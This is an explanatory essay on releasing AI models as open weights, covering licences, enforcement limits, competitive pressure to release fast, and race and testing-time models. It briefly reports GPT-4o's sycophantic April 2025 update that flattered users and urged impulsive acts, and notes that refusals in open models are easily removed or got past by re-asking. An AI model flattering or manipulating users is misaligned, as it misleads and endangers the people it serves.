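# Responsible open release of AI models, and the pressure to release fast

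## What it means to release an AI model openly

Releasing an AI model openly means publishing it in a form that other people can download, run on their own computers and change. A hosted model instead stays on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. OpenAI openly released the GPT-2 language model in 2019 and two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, but it offers the main models behind ChatGPT only as a hosted service.

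An open release makes a model's weights public. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts so that the model produces useful outputs. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking permission. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-weight" for any model whose weights the public can download.

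Producing a model's weights costs far more than copying them. The larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the models, training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The finished model takes up about 65 gigabytes and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

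### From hosted access to full openness

Publishing a model's weights is one of several ways to release it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these options from fully closed to fully open and describes how the developer's control shrinks as a release becomes more open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven levels. Two of the levels involve an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to a model, and one involves fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

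| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Full control |
| Hosted application | Send requests through an app or website | Filters, monitoring, the power to change the model or revoke access |
| API | Build the model into their own software | The same, with limits on the rate of requests |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Train a custom version on the provider's servers | The same, since the weights stay with the provider |
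| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | None over copies, beyond any licence terms |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and repeat the training | The licence terms |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | The same, for any purpose | None |

Some of these steps change much more than others. Moving from a chat application to an API widens use, but every request still passes through the provider's servers. People who can download the weights can run the model without those servers. Releasing the data and code as well mostly helps outsiders learn more about the model, although Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that training code also makes a model easier for others to reproduce and use.

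### What counts as open source

In software, "open source" has the settled meaning that anyone may use, study, change and share the program, and that its source code is provided. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains that definition, has also published an Open Source AI Definition. Version 1.0 keeps the four freedoms and, so that people can exercise them, requires the developer to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The same requirements apply when only a model's weights are released, so weights published without the code and data information don't meet the definition under any licence.

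The most disputed part of the Definition was its rule on training data, which requires developers to describe all the data but lets them withhold what they cannot lawfully share, such as patients' records. Some critics want every dataset published because outsiders cannot fully reproduce a model without its data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that such a rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data. When volunteers tested existing models against the Definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

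The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes, whereas the Initiative passes or fails them. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two qualities that people tend to confuse when they call a model "open". Completeness is how many of 17 components the developer releases, and openness is whether the licences on them are permissive. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture, final weights and documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and weights saved partway through training.

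Neither standard is always stricter than the other. Releasing the architecture, final weights and documentation under open licences is enough for Class III but does not meet the Initiative's definition. A medical model released with full code and a careful description of the private records it was trained on could meet that definition but not qualify for Class I, which requires the datasets themselves. Neither standard tests for safety, and the Initiative states explicitly that its definition does not enforce responsible development, so a model with no safeguards could meet both.

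Most models that companies advertise as open source are only open-weight, because the companies publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property, privacy and fear of misuse as the usual motives for withholding them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses gpt-oss to explain the distinction. The model's weights carry Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. But its model card describes the training data as trillions of tokens (fragments of text) with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which is too little detail for anyone to rebuild the model.

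People have used the term "open-source" loosely for years. Seger and colleagues applied it to any model with public architecture and weights, and critics call such loose use in marketing "openwashing". OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) finds that the strict definition "did not gain support" and that people now speak of open-weight models instead.

### What a developer gives up

For oversight, the important distinction is between hosted and downloadable weights, because much of what stops a commercial chatbot from helping with harm is outside the weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) distinguishes a model from the system around it, which may include content filters, usage logs and a user interface. The provider of a hosted model runs that whole system, while people who download the weights decide for themselves what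 to put around the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences of releasing a model's weights. A developer can publish filters for harmful requests and answers alongside the weights, but any user can switch them off. The developer can't monitor requests to a private copy because it never receives them, and it can't use identity checks or account bans because running a private copy doesn't require an account. If someone discovers a new way around the safeguards, the provider of a hosted model can fix the flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which users may not install.

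When a developer releases a model's weights, the ability to recall the model is the hardest loss to make up for. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, where most people find open-weight models, can delete a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues consider such deletion a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

The safeguards that remain after release are those trained into the weights, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that users with access to the weights can often reverse this tendency easily. Sometimes they can get past refusals without changing the weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after the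 testers asked again a few times.

Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get around the safeguards on hosted models at a high rate, and a thief who stole a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards just as users of an open model can. But a provider that discovers such a failure on its own servers can still respond. AISI also sees a benefit in the permanence of open weights, because no provider can alter or withdraw a model that people have come to depend on.

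### A fault that OpenAI could undo

In April 2025 OpenAI used several of these powers within a few days. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

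OpenAI's testing before launch had missed the problem. Its evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a provider places before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and about 24 hours later the faulty version was out of service.

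None of those steps would have worked for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. Casper and colleagues found that people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If the model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have issued a warning and a better version, but it could not have changed the instructions or replaced the weights on other people's machines. It also would have had no usage records of its own to reveal the fault. According to the model card, OpenAI faces the same limits with deliberate misuse, because once attackers have the weights, it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

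Operators of gpt-oss-120b can repair the model themselves, by fine-tuning it or writing new instructions, without waiting for OpenAI, which ChatGPT's users could not do. This helps people who notice a fault and want it gone, but someone who finds a dangerous fault useful will keep using the old file.

### Who publishes open-weight models, and how far they trail

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3 (from Z.ai), Kimi K3 (Moonshot), DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Alibaba). American companies also publish open-weight models, including Meta, Google, Nvidia and the startup Thinking Machines, which launched one in July 2026. Some companies publish the weights of only some of their models. The research group Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark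 as available only through an API.

Researchers usually measure the performance gap between open-weight and hosted models in months. They find the hosted model that performed about as well as the best open-weight one and count the time between the two release dates. In July 2026, AISI used this method on cyber abilities and found a lag of four to seven months. It had measured six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

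The shorter lag in AISI's range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The longer lag comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. On one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

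Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2026, it estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber abilities, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*.

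Hedlin's claim that the gap is closing is less certain. AISI's figures did narrow, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and its October figure for cyber is at the top of AISI's July range. The two groups use different tests, so these numbers do not form a single trend. AISI also cautions that its result cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. For 2026, a lag of roughly four to seven months is a fair summary. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best hosted models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

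### Care before release, and the pressure against it

A developer that cannot correct a model after releasing it has to fix problems beforehand. Proactive responsibility is the duty to find and reduce foreseeable harm before release, instead of reacting to it later or leaving it to users. This duty is broader for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because foreseeable harm includes harm from versions that other people could create by modifying the model.

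This work takes time that developers facing competition may not have. Time-to-market pressure is the incentive to release sooner because each week of delay loses them users, revenue, standing or influence. According to Epoch AI's release dates, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026 and its successor on 20 April, while Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February and GLM-5.1 eight weeks later, on 7 April. At that rate, if a company held back a finished model for two months of extra tests, a rival's model might overtake it before anyone had used it.

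These two ideas lead to the thesis that care must come before open release, because release is irreversible, and that competition works against that care. The first claim follows fairly directly from the way files spread, although how much care a model needs depends on how much harm it could add. The claim about competition needs its own evidence. Short intervals between models show that developers move fast, but they might do so by testing during training or hiring more testers, without cutting safety work. Delay also keeps the model from people who would have put it to good use, and a case for caution has to account for that loss.

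## What licences can and cannot do

A licence is a legal text, published alongside a model's weights, that sets out what people may do with them. It is the quickest precaution a developer can add to an open release, because it takes no extra training or testing. Some developers present licences as a safety measure. When a US government agency asked in 2024 whether open models could make areas such as health care and criminal justice less fair, Meta cited the acceptable-use policy of its Llama 2 model, which bans certain high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley (2024) discuss this answer in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* and advise policymakers not to take such terms at face value until a court has tested them.

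### Three kinds of licence

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than credit to the original developer. The MIT licence grants "without limitation the rights to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense" and sell the work. Neither licence restricts what the work is used for, so someone who runs a scam with an MIT-licensed model may be breaking the law without breaching the licence.

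Behavioural-use licences let people copy and modify a model but forbid certain uses, and they usually require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the same restrictions. Researchers proposed the idea in 2018, and the best-known family is RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses). The RAIL licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, forbids using it to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

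McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, compared 77 clauses from seven licences with use restrictions. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. They also found that RAIL's share of licensed models on Hugging Face rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, though RAIL ranked only fourth by downloads.

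Company licences, which a developer writes for its own models, often combine an acceptable-use policy with terms that protect the developer's business. In its policy for Llama 2, Meta told users not to "engage in, promote, incite, or facilitate the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" of others. The Llama 2 licence also barred users from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 but required the name of any derivative model to begin with "Llama".

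### What the GLM-5.3 licence requires

Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have recently switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while several leading Chinese developers have added conditions to theirs. These conditions mostly concern companies that sell access to a model, known as "model as a service".

| Model | Licence | Added condition |
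|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | None |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | Sellers of model access with group revenue above $10 billion a year must pass a security review |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Sellers of model access with group revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | An agreement above $20 million in revenue, plus a list of prohibited uses |

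The GLM-5.3 licence is unusual because its condition concerns security. The rest of the text follows the MIT licence almost word for word, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT firm noze. The condition covers businesses that let outsiders run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any twelve months, it must pass Z.ai's "security review before using the Software or its derivative works" commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out, but must do so reasonably. Companies that build the model into a specific feature of their own product are exempt, as are those that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts.

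Brand and Lambert point out that the licence never defines "affiliates", although Chinese law defines the matching term in the licence's Chinese version. A large company would therefore struggle to tell whether the condition applies to it, and could not know beforehand what it would have to show.

The condition is a narrow safeguard because it depends on a company's size and line of business, not on what anyone does with the model. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server does not trigger it, and neither do most hosting companies. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. That is less than a thousandth of Z.ai's threshold.

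A review could still do some good if it led the biggest cloud companies to filter and monitor requests, since they serve so many users. But the licence sets no standard for the review, so the review could equally become a bargaining tool. Moonshot has used its own condition that way. 虎嗅网 reports that Moonshot has discussed taking up to 30% of the revenue that firms such as Microsoft and DigitalOcean earn from hosting its model.

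### Following one forbidden use through enforcement

The Stable Diffusion licence bans uses that would "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Suppose someone uses the model to make sexual images of a real person without her consent. Stability AI, the developer, probably won't notice, because it has no access to the computer that made them. The victim might come across the images, or a prosecutor might find a website that sells them.

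Stability AI granted the licence, so it could try to enforce it. The victim is not a party to the licence, so she would normally have to rely on another law, such as a privacy law.

With ordinary software, a developer in Stability AI's position would sue for copyright infringement, since anyone who breaks the terms is using the work without permission. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for model weights in the United States. Copyright there protects what a human author creates, but the training process sets billions of weights automatically, and developers choose little more than the data and the method. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users don't need permission, and the developer can't enforce the terms by threatening to withdraw it.

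A contract claim doesn't require copyright, but contracts bind only the people who agreed to them. Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion from its official page has to click to accept the terms. But other people upload copies with the terms changed or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a third-party site that offered the model without showing any terms. Courts may also refuse to enforce an otherwise valid contract if they think it creates a private version of copyright, because federal law can override such contracts. US appeals courts disagree about when it does. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive this challenge than bans on building a competing model, because they mainly concern harm to others rather than copying.

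Anti-hacking law is unlikely to help either. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who have lawful access to a computer system do not commit a crime under the main federal hacking statute merely by breaking the system's rules. Applying this ruling, Henderson and Lemley conclude that a user who strips out a model's filter for sexual images isn't hacking, because the developer has already given the user the entire model.

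Even if Stability AI somehow won, damages might be small because it would be hard to say what the breach had cost the company. A court could order the defendant to stop, but the order would not affect anyone else's copy. Developers can do little about those other copies. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests.

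Under California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, a developer that licenses a generative model must require licensees to preserve the model's ability to embed hidden labels in AI-made content. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee is then legally required to stop using the model, but an open-weight copy would still work.

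In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images, relying on California's law against unfair business practices. When Henderson and Lemley wrote that December, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, even though people were plainly breaking them.

Cost alone doesn't explain this, since some of these developers are among the world's richest companies. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers also have reasons to avoid a ruling. Many of them train on data collected from websites whose terms forbid it. If a developer won, website owners could use the judgment against it, and if it lost, the precedent could weaken every other term the developer relies on.

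### Whether restrictions survive copying

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 320,065 links on Hugging Face between a model and a derivative of it, and found that the licence changed in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Llama and Google's Gemma, to permissive ones or ones that require people to share their modifications. Gemma's licence at the time required anyone who shared a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, yet derivatives of Gemma that changed licence most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

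The 15% figure probably understates the problem for restricted models, because more than 60% of the licences listed on Hugging Face are permissive, and a derivative of a permissively licensed model has no restrictions on use to lose. The study also relies on the licence labels that uploaders choose, and some may have picked the wrong one by accident. An accidental label has much the same effect on the next user, since someone who downloads a derivative labelled MIT has no reason to look for a list of forbidden uses.

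In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) took 9,112 popular models, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that called them, and compared each program's licence with the model's. The two licences conflicted in 35.5% of about 362,000 pairings. Most conflicts involved a program under a permissive licence using a model with an AI-specific licence, a category that includes licences restricting use. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the program also had one in only 0.4% of cases.

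The headline figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. A program that calls a model usually doesn't contain the weights, which the program's users download from Hugging Face. Programmers who put an MIT licence on their own code aren't necessarily claiming to relicense the model. Jewitt and colleagues still count a conflict, because many AI licences require applications to include the original terms. When they applied two older sets of rules, which largely ignore such requirements, the conflict rate dropped to 1.1% and 3.2%. The researchers see this as a flaw in the older rules, and they may be right.

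The study gives good evidence that use restrictions rarely appear in the licences of software built on restricted models. It doesn't show that a third of developers use models in forbidden ways, because it compared licences and did not examine behaviour. Developers seem more likely to have omitted the restrictions through carelessness than defiance. Jewitt and colleagues blame convenience and limited awareness, and they calculate that programmers could resolve 86% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their own code.

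### Whether use restrictions are worth having

Defenders of use restrictions can accept most of this and still want them. McDuff and colleagues argue that without such licences, researchers who can't afford lawyers often have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it at all. They add that laws take years to pass and have to be general, while a developer knows the weaknesses of its own model. For example, an error-prone translation system may be fine for holidaymakers but dangerous in a hospital, so its licence can restrict its use in hospitals.

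A licence that lists forbidden uses sets a norm even if nobody sues to enforce it. It also gives hosting platforms a stated reason to remove a model. In the United States, a licence could forbid some hate speech and disinformation that the First Amendment stops lawmakers from banning.

Licences probably have the most influence over companies with reputations to lose. Microsoft has lawyers and customers and wants to stay on good terms with model developers, so it has reason to negotiate with Moonshot whether or not a court would enforce the Kimi K3 licence. The same pressures could stop an established software firm from selling a crime-prediction tool built on BLOOM, but they would hardly affect someone making fake sexual images under a false name. Use restrictions are therefore more useful against harmful products from legitimate businesses than against crime.

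Advocates of open source object on principle to restrictions on use. Their definition includes the freedom to use software for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative refused to recognise Llama 2's licence as open source. A restriction lets one developer decide for everyone who builds on its work, and that developer may decide badly. Henderson and Lemley, who have some sympathy for responsible-use terms, think a blanket ban on medical diagnosis could do more harm than good if it became common. Restrictions also multiply, and one developer interviewed by McDuff and colleagues said people found it hard to tell one custom licence from another. The researchers want standard clauses for that reason.

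The objection is strongest against broad bans on useful activities. It is weaker against bans on harassment or fraud, but the licence adds little there because such conduct is often already illegal. This leaves a fairly small group of restrictions that are widely acceptable and not already law. They are worth including in a licence, but a developer shouldn't treat them as a substitute for safety work.

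Changing a model's licence from MIT to RAIL doesn't change its behaviour, and developers don't always train their models to follow the terms they set. Several developers' terms forbid unsupervised medical, legal or financial advice, but Henderson and Lemley report that the models don't refuse requests for it. They urge developers to put more effort into technical measures and less into contracts.

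## How time-to-market pressure shortens safety work

Technical safety work takes time, unlike adding a licence. A developer that has finished training a model has to decide how many weeks to spend testing and fixing it before publishing the weights. That decision depends on why the developer wants to publish and how much it would lose if a rival released a model first.

### Why companies give models away

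*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. A developer can still benefit commercially from giving the model away if it earns money from something else. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for it. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of that growth to developers who built on the free Qwen models and paid Alibaba to run them. Nvidia has a similar commercial reason to offer its Nemotron models, because people who customise AI need chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

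Releasing early helps a developer most when other companies build their own products on its model. Hugging Face has counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure to motivate a formal account of the value of early adoption. A company that adapts a model for its customers learns how that model behaves and where it fails. This makes the next model from the same family cheaper to adapt than a rival's, so the developer whose model the company adopts first has an advantage when a competitor arrives.

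Openness does not always strengthen that advantage, because public tools and configurations make it easier to switch to a competitor. Xu and colleagues find that when customers learn little from experience, a developer does best by being fully open and charging a high fee until they leave. When experience matters more, the developer restricts openness to keep them. When experience matters a great deal, the developer lowers its fee and opens up again, though not completely.

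A free model also limits what rivals can charge. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 when it released the model in January 2025, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Anyone could host R1, so DeepSeek could not have raised its price far above the cost of renting the chips. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices became the reference point for the Chinese market, even for customers who never switched. Cheap alternatives hurt companies with large revenues more than they hurt newcomers.

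Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in March 2024 that if he had a leading model, releasing it openly would "very likely be irrational", and that companies trailing the leaders were more likely to do so. Moonshot later published the weights of Kimi K2, and in August 2025 Yang described the decision as part belief and part strategy. For example, he said, a startup could train a specialised legal agent on top of K2, which would bring Moonshot a customer it could not have reached alone.

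Other companies have changed their release policies as their position shifted. Baidu had kept its models closed but began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Meta had kept Muse Spark's weights private, but by August 2026 it had released the open-weight Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*.

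Open release may also help with recruiting, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that contributing to open source "earns us respect". OraCore's *China’s Open-Source AI Play Is Pressuring U.S. Labs* reports that a former Hugging Face employee sees open models as a "talent signal". Neither remark is enough to show whether engineers choose employers for this reason.

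Observers disagree about whether a shortage of chips explains why Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it could not meet demand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Scientific American) that publishing the weights lets such a company use computing capacity that others have built. Kotasthane and colleagues reject scarcity as the main explanation, because Alibaba has China's largest cloud business and is also the country's most prolific publisher of weights. Chan's account fits Moonshot well, but Alibaba has enough other reasons to publish its weights.

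### What a late release costs

Most of these gains shrink if a rival releases a similar model first. Developers can easily switch models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hundreds of them. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter traffic handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. Usage of these models almost tripled over those six months, but usage of other models grew much faster.

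Investors also seem to think that AI companies lose money when a competitor's model overtakes theirs. Before Kimi K3 appeared, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, as Moonshot released K3, Z.ai's shares fell 35.1% and those of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, fell 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish open-weight models but have other large businesses, fell 0.7% and 1.3%. Taboga warns that other news also moved markets on those days, including a wider fall in chip stocks, and does not claim that K3 caused the losses. Still, the pattern suggests that time-to-market pressure is greatest for companies that sell little except their latest model.

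The wider market probably moves more slowly than OpenRouter suggests. Among US businesses that pay for AI through the finance company Ramp, only 6.1% were paying for platforms that serve open models in July, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). But slow customers do not necessarily reduce the sales a developer loses by delaying. If customers switch easily, a developer that is three weeks late loses about three weeks of sales and can win customers back with a better model, but it may lose them for years if they build their products around whichever model came first.

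### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this kind of rivalry affects caution. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

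Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures "enmity" between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, every team takes full precautions.

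More rivals therefore mean less safety in this case, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by gambling. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, since it will probably lose if it is careful. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind.

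Extra rivals can make the race safer, though, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. Only weak teams then take safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity e = 0.5 and importance of capability µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. When both enmity and the importance of capability are low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities rather than only their own.

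A race to publish open weights is less extreme than the race in the theoretical model because there is no single prize, and a company that loses one round can release another model a few months later. But the incentives to be careful are weaker. Each team in the theoretical model suffers fully from the disaster it causes and still cuts corners, whereas a company that publishes a harmful AI model bears only part of the harm. Open-weight developers also know a lot about each other, since anyone can download a rival's model and test it. Their situation is therefore closest to the table's bottom row. Secrecy would be an awkward remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it makes trust and agreements harder.

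The race model assumes that people respond to these incentives, an assumption researchers can test with volunteers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found that players took more risks after their opponent had done so.

### Why software companies sell first and fix later

A company may release a product too early even when it isn't in a race for supremacy. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, who studied the economics of computer security, called the attitude of "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets (TaoSecurity, *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007).

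*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) explains why a software company can profit by releasing a product with more bugs, building a large market, and fixing the bugs afterwards. The company pays once to write a patch, and sending it to another customer costs almost nothing, so the repair cost per customer falls as the market grows. A carmaker lacks this advantage because it has to repair every car it recalls. A software company that invests more in its ability to patch can also enter the market earlier.

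In Arora and colleagues' model, a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it also sells fewer copies than would be best and so gains less from patching. Adding a competitor can correct this delay, because the company with the more valuable product then enters the market earlier than the monopolist would. Its customers get a buggier product at first, but they get it sooner and with better support.

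Releasing early and fixing problems later depends on patches reaching the copies that cause harm. With open weights, patches reach only the users who choose to install them, and people who misuse a model have no reason to. For deliberate misuse, having many users is therefore no longer a reason to release early, because each download is another copy that the developer cannot repair.

*Patching the Cloud* supports part of this contrast. It compares a vendor that runs its software for customers with one whose customers run it themselves. The hosting vendor bears more of the cost of defects, yet it profits most by releasing earlier and with more defects than the other vendor. A developer that is about to lose control of its product would therefore be mistaken to copy a hosted service's release schedule.

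### A worked model of testing time

A simple model shows how much difference this could make. It is only illustrative, and its numbers describe no real release. Suppose a finished AI model contains a serious flaw with probability p₀. Testing finds and fixes the flaw at a steady rate k, so the chance that it survives t weeks of testing is p₀·exp(−kt). A surviving flaw does harm H, but patching after release removes a share r of that harm. The developer bears a share s of what is left, for example through lost customers or lawsuits. Each week of testing costs it c, including the business it loses to rivals. Its total expected cost is:

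c·t + s(1 − r)·H·p₀·exp(−kt)

Another week of testing is worthwhile as long as it lowers the second term by more than c. The best testing time is:

t = (1/k) · ln( s(1 − r)·H·p₀·k / c )

If this is negative, the developer does best to release at once.

Let p₀ = 0.2, k = 0.5, H = 1,000 and c = 5. Society as a whole bears all the harm, so s = 1. If the developer publishes open weights and patches remove none of the harm (r = 0), the expected harm of releasing immediately is 200. Each week of testing costs 5. The first week removes 79 of the expected harm, the sixth removes 6.5, and the seventh would remove only 3.9, so the best time to stop is after 6.0 weeks.

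| Whose costs count, and the kind of release | Share of harm (s) | Removed by patches (r) | Weekly cost of delay (c) | Best testing time | Chance the flaw survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society, hosted model | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.8 weeks | 5% |
| Society, open weights | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6.0 weeks | 1% |
| Firm, open weights | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 1.4 weeks | 10% |
| Firm under strong rivalry, open weights | 0.1 | 0 | 12 | None | 20% |

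The release delay that is best for society is 3.2 weeks longer when the developer loses the ability to patch the model. This difference depends only on how fast testing works and how much patching would have helped. It is therefore the same whether the possible harm is large or small, as long as some testing is worthwhile in both cases. If half the harm came from faults that users would willingly patch, the best delay for open weights would be 4.6 weeks.

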